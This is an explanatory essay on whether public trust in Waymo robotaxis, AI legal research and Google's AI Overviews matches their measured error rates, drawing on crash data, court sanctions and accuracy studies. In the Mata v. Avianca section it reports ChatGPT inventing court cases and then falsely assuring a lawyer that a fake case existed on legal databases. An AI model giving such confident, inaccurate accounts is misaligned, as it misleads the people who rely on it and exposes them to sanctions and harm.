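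In an experiment published in 2018, Anania and colleagues found that people became more willing to ride in a driverless vehicle after reading positive information about the technology and less willing after reading negative information. This fits the jump after the Tempe crash but can't explain why the jump lasted, because participants answered right after reading.

### How often the cars crash

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American robotaxi service and publishes the most detailed record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives these crash rates, counting every crash regardless of who was at fault:

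| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Three is a small number, but even if Waymo was lucky and would normally have had nine, its crash rate would be roughly 85% below the human rate.

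Waymo's own researchers did the calculations and published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. Anyone can download the data and check the crashes against the reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. The human figures are harder to establish. The researchers used police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. This weighting matters because the human injury rate varies more by location than Waymo's does. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's is 0.67 and 0.56, so Waymo's lead is larger in San Francisco mostly because people crash more often there.

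The researchers also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower rather than 82%. The airbag figures have no such correction and still show an 82% gap. Robotaxis often travel empty, which could lower their injury rate because there are fewer people inside to hurt, but this doesn't affect the airbag figures because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

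The researchers also couldn't adjust for time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re accounted for the cars' age by comparing insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with claims for recent models, and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody has a good count of the miles they drive. Waymo's cars also keep to city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so their record doesn't show much about how safely they would drive in snow or on country roads.

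### What one death would show

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. This estimate is rough, since the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. If Waymo's cars were five times as safe, the expected number of deaths would be 0.6.

Suppose exactly one person had died in those 271 million miles. The chance of exactly one death is 15% if the cars are as dangerous as human drivers and 33% if they are five times safer. The death would lead the news, but it would favor the second hypothesis by about two to one. A reader who heard only about the death could easily conclude the opposite. In Tempe, by contrast, one death in a few million miles was strong evidence that the system was dangerous.

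Measuring the death rate with any precision would take several hundred million more miles, and by then the software will have changed. Waymo already pools the miles from many software versions, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo finished installing a software correction on November 17, 2025, and recalled the software that December. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA opened an inquiry on November 6, 2026, into whether the correction had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most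 of the reported incidents came after the correction, and Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

Most of the incidents happened after the correction, so it failed to stop the problem. This doesn't show that the cars got worse, because that period lasted almost a year and the service was growing. The table of crash rates includes none of these incidents, so a parent in Austin could accept every number in it and still have good reason to distrust a Waymo near a school bus.

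In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB is investigating, and NHTSA opened its own evaluation on January 28. Waymo's record includes seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected at the human rate, so one more changes its estimated rate very little. Investigators can still learn things the rate doesn't show, such as whether the software slows down enough near children.

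### People who have ridden in one

In recent polls, opinion divides most sharply between people who have ridden in a driverless car and people who haven't. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026. About 7% had ridden in a driverless car, and 72% of those riders said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else.

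This gap could appear even if riding never changed anyone's mind, because people who were already comfortable are the most likely to book a ride. Riders were also younger, richer and better educated than average, and all three traits are associated with greater comfort. To find out whether riding reduces fear, researchers would have to question the same people before and after their first ride, and preferably offer free rides to a random half of them.

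Living in a city with robotaxis does not seem to be enough to make people trust them. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) covers 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo had driven 67 million miles by June. Only 5% had recently used a robotaxi, and most doubted that the cars were safe. Britons, who had little chance to ride in one, were the most wary of eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy. But countries differ in many other ways, and the two polls asked different questions, so they can't show how a local service affects opinion.

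### Why "safer than a human" does not satisfy people

In a 2019 study, Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people which levels of traffic risk they would accept. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Waymo's injury rate, 5.6 times lower than that of human drivers, would meet that standard if deaths followed the same ratio. Yet about six in ten drivers told AAA in 2025 that they were afraid of self-driving vehicles.

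People demand extreme safety from driverless cars partly because they compare the cars with their own driving. In three experiments with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced this demand to algorithm aversion and to people's belief that they drive better than average. That belief can be true of most drivers. If a tenth of drivers had half of all crashes, everyone else's crash rate would be 44% below the average, and a car that was safer than average could still be less safe than most people's own driving. They would be wrong to refuse a car that was 82% safer than average, though, unless they were exceptionally good drivers or drove mostly in conditions that the car hadn't faced.

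People also want control. In AAA's 2020 poll, 72% said they would feel safer if they could take over when something went wrong, and 69% if there was a human backup driver. Three in four respondents to the 2026 survey wanted manual control, and riders wanted it as much as non-riders did, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the preference. A human backup doesn't guarantee safety, though, since the backup driver in the Tempe crash was watching television.

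Other reasons for a higher standard are stronger. A software fault can recur across 2,895 cars, while a person who drives past a school bus endangers the children at one stop. Pedestrians bear the risk without agreeing to it or getting a ride. In a 2018 AAA survey, 63% of American adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle. People who can't check a company's figures may reasonably want a wide safety margin, particularly after Cruise. In AAA's 2020 poll, the most common request, made by 57%, was for more information about who would be legally responsible for a crash. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support autonomous vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, a position someone who knew the exact crash rate could also hold.

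The main argument against a very high standard is that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that compared releasing cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years until they are much safer, and found that early release could prevent more harm. The argument is strong where the safety advantage is well established, but weaker for a new operator whose cars have driven few miles, because nobody yet knows whether they are safer than human drivers.

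*Robotaxis still not mainstream* (hi-tech.ua) describes an American survey in which 32% of respondents would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. Because safety is not the issue for these people, no crash statistic could persuade them, and their refusal isn't evidence of miscalibrated trust.

The polls don't measure how miscalibrated the public's trust is, because AAA asks whether people are afraid, not how often they think the cars crash. The closest evidence is from the 2026 survey, in which only about one in five respondents trusted that AI-powered transportation is more reliable. If the rest had Waymo's city driving in mind, most of them trusted it too little. But they may just as well have been thinking of Tesla's Autopilot, or of being stranded by a car that won't move.

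### Regulators told the companies apart

AAA's question covers self-driving vehicles as a class, so its answers can't show whether people distinguish between companies. Regulators have distinguished between them. After the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests but let Waymo continue, and Waymo opened a commercial service near Phoenix that December. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission both suspended Cruise's permits after the San Francisco collision. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers in the city, and in March 2024 the commission allowed the company to expand to Los Angeles. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

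The DMV said it suspended Cruise because its cars were unsafe and because it had misrepresented safety information. We can't tell from one case whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had disclosed everything. Waymo has kept operating through the school-bus recall and the Santa Monica investigation, but that doesn't necessarily mean regulators were more lenient with it. No one has reported an injury in the school-bus incidents, and they came under NHTSA, which usually deals with a defect by investigating it and seeking a recall. California can withdraw a company's permission to run driverless cars on its roads.

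## Fabricated citations in court filings

Nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI, so their error rate can't be calculated the way Waymo's crashes per mile can. Courts learn about AI errors mainly when a judge or an opposing lawyer catches one. The first such error to become famous was in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in a New York federal court.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline and needed earlier decisions to support this. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how Schwartz looked for them.

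Schwartz's firm subscribed to a research service, Fastcase, that gave it only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue his side, then to provide case law, specific holdings and more cases. ChatGPT produced case summaries and excerpts, and at least six of the decisions Schwartz later cited did not exist.

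Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase. He also searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, could not find it, and did not tell the court. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for style and looked up none of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed his research was reliable.

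Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases. Castel couldn't find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got extra time by falsely saying he was on vacation, then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from ChatGPT attached. The *Varghese* excerpt began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about being turned away from an overbooked flight. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases.

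In June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge the fake opinions named as an author. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He faulted the lawyers mainly for standing by the cases after others had questioned them.

Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up" and assumed a missing case might be unpublished or hard to access. Castel did not accept that Schwartz still believed this by early May, when the court first threatened sanctions. By then Schwartz had failed to find *Varghese* and knew that neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find the cases. Castel concluded that Schwartz had good reason to think *Varghese* did not exist and consciously avoided confirming it. If Schwartz initially held the belief he described, one well-publicized example could have corrected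 it, but publicity can do less to stop a lawyer who suspects a case is fake and avoids finding out.

### How a model cites a case that does not exist

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which token is likely to come next. Its training data includes many legal citations, which follow a strict pattern. The fabricated citation for *Varghese* was 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which would refer to a 2019 decision by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, starting on page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series.

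Each part of the fabricated citation is a plausible continuation of what comes before it. A case about a flight would probably be named after a passenger and an airline, and volume 925 contains decisions from 2019. The fake opinion named three real appeals judges, two of whom sat on the Eleventh Circuit. But predicting likely text does not guarantee that all the parts belong to the same case. The page number led to a decision by another court, the docket number belonged to an unrelated case, and the third judge sat on the Fifth Circuit.

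For a landmark case, the model has seen the same name and numbers together many times, so the most likely citation is usually the right one. For an obscure case, it may have little more than the general pattern to go on. Better Than Good's *Why AI models hallucinate* summarizes an OpenAI paper that makes a similar point, that a model can't reliably recall facts that appear only once in its training data. The best answer then is "I don't know." But Schwartz kept asking for cases that supported his side, and a list is a more natural reply to that request than an admission that there may be none. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the computer scientist Dan Klein calls these systems "plausibility engines" because their makers train them for qualities such as helpfulness and user satisfaction rather than for truth.

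Asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real did not verify the case, because ChatGPT generated its reassurance the same way it had generated the citation, without looking anything up.

Research tools for lawyers usually search a legal database first and give the model passages related to the question, which it uses to write its answer. This makes invented cases rarer because the model can copy real citations from those passages. But the search may miss the most relevant case or return one that a later court has overruled. The model may also misread a passage, alter a quotation or add a case from its training.

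Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the errors in real filings into five types:

- The case does not exist.
- The name belongs to one case and the numbers to another.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation does not appear in the case.
- The case is real but does not support the argument.

A database lookup can reveal an error of the first two types. To find the others, someone has to read the decision.

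Legal databases may also contain fabricated opinions. Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order as an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded the opinion's full text and linked the citations in it. Within days they had replaced the text with an image.

### How often the tools are wrong

Makers of legal research tools once advertised that searching a database had solved the problem. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers also counted answers that got the law wrong or cited a real source that did not support them, so these figures are not rates of invented citations.

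Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, argues in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) that the study was already dated when it came out and that using it against current products is foolish. He thinks claiming that these products never hallucinate is equally foolish.

A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, also included human lawyers. In July 2025 it put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT, three legal AI products and lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Graders who did not know where each answer came from scored it for accuracy, quality of sources and presentation. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT and the legal products were about equally accurate, at around 80%, but the legal products scored 6 points higher on their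 sources.

On this evidence, a lawyer who rejects using AI for research because it is sometimes wrong should be at least as worried about research done without it. But vendors could withdraw before publication, and some that had signed up for the research test chose not to appear in it, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's products perform. The lawyers also all came through one firm, and they still did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question. A wrong answer is also a different error from an invented case, because judges do not usually fine lawyers for reading a real case in a way they disagree with.

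Liu and colleagues measured invented citations directly by giving eight models 92 drafting requests modeled on filings that had got people into trouble. Each model had at some time been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted a citation as invented only if the case did not exist or its name and numbers did not match. The last column below gives the chance that a brief with ten citations contains at least one fake, assuming that errors are independent.

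| Model | Invented or mismatched citations | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 49% |

Errors probably cluster in the same briefs, which would mean fewer briefs contain one. Still, a user who noticed only that most of GPT-5.1's citations were real could badly underestimate the risk of filing a whole brief unchecked. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and these results don't cover paid research tools or current models.

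### Did publicity make lawyers careful?

Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls predicting in 2023 that the *Mata* story would "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against the same mistake, and calls the prediction naive. He was writing about a database that Charlotin had just started, which on May 25, 2025, listed 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

The list grew quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports 712 decisions by late December, about 90% of them from 2025. The database showed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026, and the legal data company Vaquill recorded 2,184 on October 10. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by November 23.

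These totals count errors but don't show how often they occur. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It isn't meant to track fake citations that no court noticed. The total would therefore have risen as AI use grew, even if each filing had become less likely to contain an error. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites surveys in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

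Detection and reporting improved as well. An ABA Journal article that Currier reposted describes courts admonishing lawyers for failing to notice fake citations in their opponents' filings, which gives lawyers a reason to check. Charlotin finds cases for his database partly through referrals, and he gave four or five interviews a week in its first six months, so press coverage of the count probably helped raise it. Counts also differ by source, even for a single country. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American cases, while UNC Law Library found 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

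About 720 of those 1,058 cases were in federal courts. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. The comparison fits Charlotin's own view that there are not that many hallucination cases, all things considered. But it doesn't show how risky it is to use AI for a brief, because most fakes may go unnoticed and nobody knows how many briefs involved AI.

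The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. Some of this decline may disappear as he adds older cases. His total rose by 150 between October 10 and November 23, so at least 33 of the additions dated from before the fourth quarter. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and if he is right, the decline is weak evidence that lawyers have become more careful.

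The earlier growth also doesn't prove that the publicity failed. The database records only people whom the warnings did not reach or did not stop, so it omits any lawyer who read about *Mata*, checked a citation and deleted it. Comparing lawyers with everyone else is slightly more informative, because lawyers heard far more about these cases. If the warnings had worked mainly on lawyers, their share of the American cases should have dropped. It was 42% in October 2025 and 40% a year later, while the number of cases grew more than fivefold. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because lawyers may also have adopted AI faster than people without lawyers did.

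Some of the lawyers caught citing invented cases had heard the warnings about AI. LLRX quotes one who hesitated to use AI because of "horror stories" about invented case law, then started using a product called Eve after its maker gave presentations at the firm and described its safeguards. Another lawyer, who had to pay $3,500, cited LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations in his defense. These lawyers were sensibly trying to distinguish professional tools from chatbots, since the professional tools did make fewer errors, but they took the lower error rate to mean that they didn't need to check the output.

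In one case, the lawyer at fault led his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, when the lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. Masnick describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Lawyers like these must have been warned. Many lawyers say they had no time to check, an old problem that another news story about ChatGPT will not solve.

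### Whose errors come to light

Most of the American cases involve people who represent themselves. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 such cases and 587 involving a lawyer. Liu and colleagues note that people who represent themselves stand to gain the most from AI but are also the least able to check it. They often don't know that AI can invent cases, and they usually have no access to the commercial databases. Most reported British cases also involve people without lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October.

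Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer was responsible. Of the 129 firms and public bodies involved, half were solo practices, 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms with more than 1,000. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

Most American law firms are small, so they would fill most of the list even if every firm were equally careful. However, small firms have less money for research databases (the *Mata* lawyers had only a limited subscription) and fewer people to check a draft. Testing whether they make more errors would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files.

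Courts identified the software in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, and Westlaw's AI tools came second with six. These figures can't show which tool is more reliable, because ChatGPT is also the product that most people use.

Judges have issued rulings with the same kinds of errors. Bloomberg Government reports that Senator Chuck Grassley criticized two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, in 2025 for publishing faulty decisions. They told him that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both rulings had gone out without the usual review. In Georgia, a trial judge signed a divorce order that relied on two nonexistent cases, and an appeals court threw it out in June 2025. A fake case is more dangerous in a ruling than in a brief, because the opposing side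 and the judge can catch an error in a brief, while a ruling takes effect unless somebody challenges it.

### Escalating penalties

In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge wrote that penalties for fake citations tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000, but much larger ones followed. A court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500 that December, and a law firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations. The highest American total that Vaquill found was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The largest sums mostly compensate opponents for the hours they spent exposing the fakes, so they depend on lawyers' fees as well as on how angry the judge was.

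The typical penalty has hardly changed. Vaquill's median penalty for American lawyers is $3,000, based mostly on decisions from 2025 and 2026, and covers only the 158 of 587 entries that record a payment. Only 116 entries record a professional sanction, but some of those sanctions are severe. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the West, suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over false citations in three filings.

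Judges often punish lawyers more for hiding fabricated citations than for filing them. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette*, a "correction" deleted the fake cases but kept the claims they had supported, and the court treated it as a cover-up. Judge Castel had written that the record would look quite different if the *Mata* lawyers had admitted the problem early. In each case the court was judging how far it could trust a particular lawyer, and an attempt to hide a mistake is good evidence of that regardless of how reliable ChatGPT is.

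Liu and colleagues quote judges who found that light penalties had failed to deter fabricated citations. But penalties work best on people who know they are taking a risk. A fine can't deter people without lawyers who have never heard of invented citations, because they don't expect to be fined.

### Rules about citations and rules about AI

Castel punished Schwartz and LoDuca under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, which already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing anything. Many courts and professional bodies have since added rules or guidance, some addressing unchecked citations and others the software.

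In May 2026, Florida's supreme court changed its rules to require filings to verify that the legal authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. The duty is the same for work by ChatGPT, Westlaw or a person, and it will remain useful if the error rate of AI falls. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, goes further toward calibration because it makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, although it gives no numbers.

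Outright bans on AI are poorly calibrated because they treat finding a precedent and tidying a paragraph as equally dangerous. Judge Michael Newman, of the federal court in southern Ohio, prohibited the use of AI in preparing filings, with an exception for ordinary search engines. Such a ban reduces the risk of invented cases if people obey it, but it is hard to decide which tools count as AI. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that Grammarly, which many people use for proofreading, appears among the tools in Charlotin's database. A narrower ban on ChatGPT would not cover the legal products that have also produced errors.

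Rules that require lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI are harder to classify. Judge Brantley Starr of Texas introduced an early one in May 2023, days after the *Mata* story reached the national press. Lawyers in his court had to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The timing suggests a reaction to the headlines, but the second option required the check that the *Mata* lawyers had failed to do. The Fifth Circuit considered a similar rule for all its cases but declined to adopt it.

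Disclosure of AI use helps a judge decide which filings to check only if it separates riskier filings from safer ones. It plausibly did in 2023, when few lawyers used AI, but if almost all lawyers use it, almost every filing will carry the same notice. The notice may still make lawyers stop and think before signing, although Pfefferkorn expects some to certify that they understand the risk and then file fake citations anyway.

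Castel listed cynicism about the legal system among the harms of fake opinions, along with wasted time and damage to the reputations of the judges whose names appeared on them. A court embarrassed by such filings may reasonably adopt a rule to protect public confidence, even where errors are rare. But a rule that reassures the public without catching fakes could make that confidence less deserved.

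Other proposals would make checking easier. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to make filers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. This would force most filers to look for the case, though the *Mata* lawyers submitted copies of cases that did not exist. Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to all court decisions, plain warnings for people without lawyers, and automatic screening of filings.

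Their own tests suggest that screening could help a reader but not replace one. When they planted errors in old briefs and let GPT-5 search legal databases, it found 84.4% of them. It was good at spotting nonexistent cases but caught only about half of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often leave out the official pagination. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A clerk might save little time if they had to investigate every warning, but would miss fabricated citations if they learned to ignore the warnings.

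### Lawyers keep using AI

Surveys show little sign that the scandals have driven lawyers away from AI. Hicks cites a 2026 industry report that most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work, and notes that use among summer associates is nearly universal. Law students are more divided, and many worry about relying on AI. Berkeley's law school now bars it for most coursework.

Lawyers' high use of AI does not show that they trust its citations. An associate may use AI to summarize documents but never to find precedents, or may ask it for precedents and read every one. Continued use is reasonable if people check the results, given how AI compared with lawyers in Vals AI's test.

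Judges' written opinions offer some evidence of their attitudes toward AI, which are more measured than the headlines. A bankruptcy court in North Carolina recognized that AI could improve access to justice for people without lawyers. The Sixth Circuit, after a lawyer admitted using a Thomson Reuters product, warned that even tools from trusted legal companies carry a risk of errors. But judges mostly write about AI when someone has just misused it, so their opinions aren't a representative sample of what judges think.

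Lawyers can also rely on AI unintentionally. In November 2026 a senior prosecutor in England drew criticism for citing a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an ordinary internet search.

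## Wrong answers in Google's AI summaries

Since 2024 Google has placed AI answers, which it calls AI Overviews, above its usual list of links. A similar AI answer was behind the English prosecutor's mistake. Unlike a lawyer who opens ChatGPT, someone who searches on Google may get an AI Overview without asking for one. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out that many people may not realize a machine wrote it.

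### The Bard advertisement

One of Google's most expensive AI errors came before AI Overviews. On February 6, 2023, Google advertised Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, with a short video on Twitter. In the video, someone asks what new discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers is that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. According to Quartz, the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay spotted the mistake, and Reuters and *New Scientist* then reported it.

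Two days after the video appeared, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9%, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong* also reports that a Google presentation the same day disappointed investors and did not explain when Bard's technology would become part of its search engine. Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's abilities the day before. Investors may have sold because Google seemed to be falling behind, whatever they thought of Bard's accuracy.

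Google chose this example for an advertisement and could have found the error with a quick search, so it was fair to doubt how carefully the company checked its work.

### Glue, rocks and fake screenshots

Google began rolling out AI Overviews to everyone in the United States on May 14, 2024. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that within days people were sharing a pizza recipe that included glue and an answer that recommended eating one rock a day.

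AI Overviews found these answers on the web, whereas ChatGPT had invented its court cases. Like the legal research tools, the feature searches first, then a version of Google's Gemini model summarizes the results. *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* traces the glue suggestion to a satirical Reddit comment about how to get cheese to stick to pizza. The comment was on the right topic, but the summary presented the joke as advice.

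Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's explanation two weeks after the launch, gives a similar account of the answer about eating rocks. Hardly anyone had ever asked how many rocks to eat, so there were few serious pages about it. The AI Overview summarized and linked to a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website, so the answer was absurd even though it matched its source.

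Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. If so, some people lowered their trust because of errors that never happened. Google had an obvious interest in saying this. It suggested that people run the searches themselves, but doing so could not show whether a screenshot was real, because AI Overviews can give different answers to the same question seconds apart and Google was already removing some of the bad ones.

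Google made two claims in its defense, neither of which gives an error rate. It said AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays an extract from a web page, but did not say how accurate the snippets were. It also said it had found content that broke its policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. Those policies cover things like harmful or obscene content, so an ordinary factual mistake would not necessarily count.

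Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions and stopped showing summaries for them, and it limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead people. It also restricted AI Overviews for kinds of queries where they had not proved helpful, and tightened the rules for health. Some of these changes reduced the number of bad answers because Google showed fewer summaries.

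The changes did not stop AI Overviews from repeating made-up material. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had invented. A day later, Google's AI put him first on its own list and cited the fake win.

### Liver tests

A wrong range for a blood test is harder to notice than glue in a recipe. In January 2026, Gregory's *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* reported that a *Guardian* investigation had found false information about liver function tests in AI Overviews, which experts called dangerous for people with serious liver disease. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reproduces a complaint that the summaries ignored factors such as patients' age and sex.

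Google then removed the summaries for two questions. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026), they asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and for "liver function tests". IBTimes UK reported that slightly different wording could still bring up a summary. Google had said in 2024 that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, but the visible effect here was close to a one-by-one fix. In a later article, Gregory reported that Google also played down the warnings that its medical answers might be wrong.

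In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). In July the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated Google's search AI an "unacceptable risk" for children after running more than 2,600 searches from child accounts. Google disputed the findings (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). Neither the ruling nor the rating shows how often AI Overviews are wrong.

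### What Oumi measured

The AI startup Oumi tried to measure the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times*, which published the results in April 2026. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reprints the article. Oumi ran 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI compiled to test language models. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model behind them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

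Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the answers. The *Times* reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. The links can also be little help when an answer is wrong. For example, Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. It linked to a Facebook page that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it and a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

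Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), makes the comparison look less reliable. The 37% and 56% figures come from only 158 questions for which Oumi could compare both versions, and they are shares of all answers, including wrong ones. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. A rise that large is still unlikely to be due to chance. In a larger sample of 1,609 summaries from February, 57% of the correct ones lacked full support.

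"Full support" is a strict standard, because one unsupported detail fails a summary even if the summary answers the question correctly. The February summaries contained about three claims each, and the linked pages supported 67% of the claims. If claims were supported independently of one another, only 30% of three-claim summaries would pass. Oumi also compared each summary only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, although the summary may have drawn on other parts of those pages.

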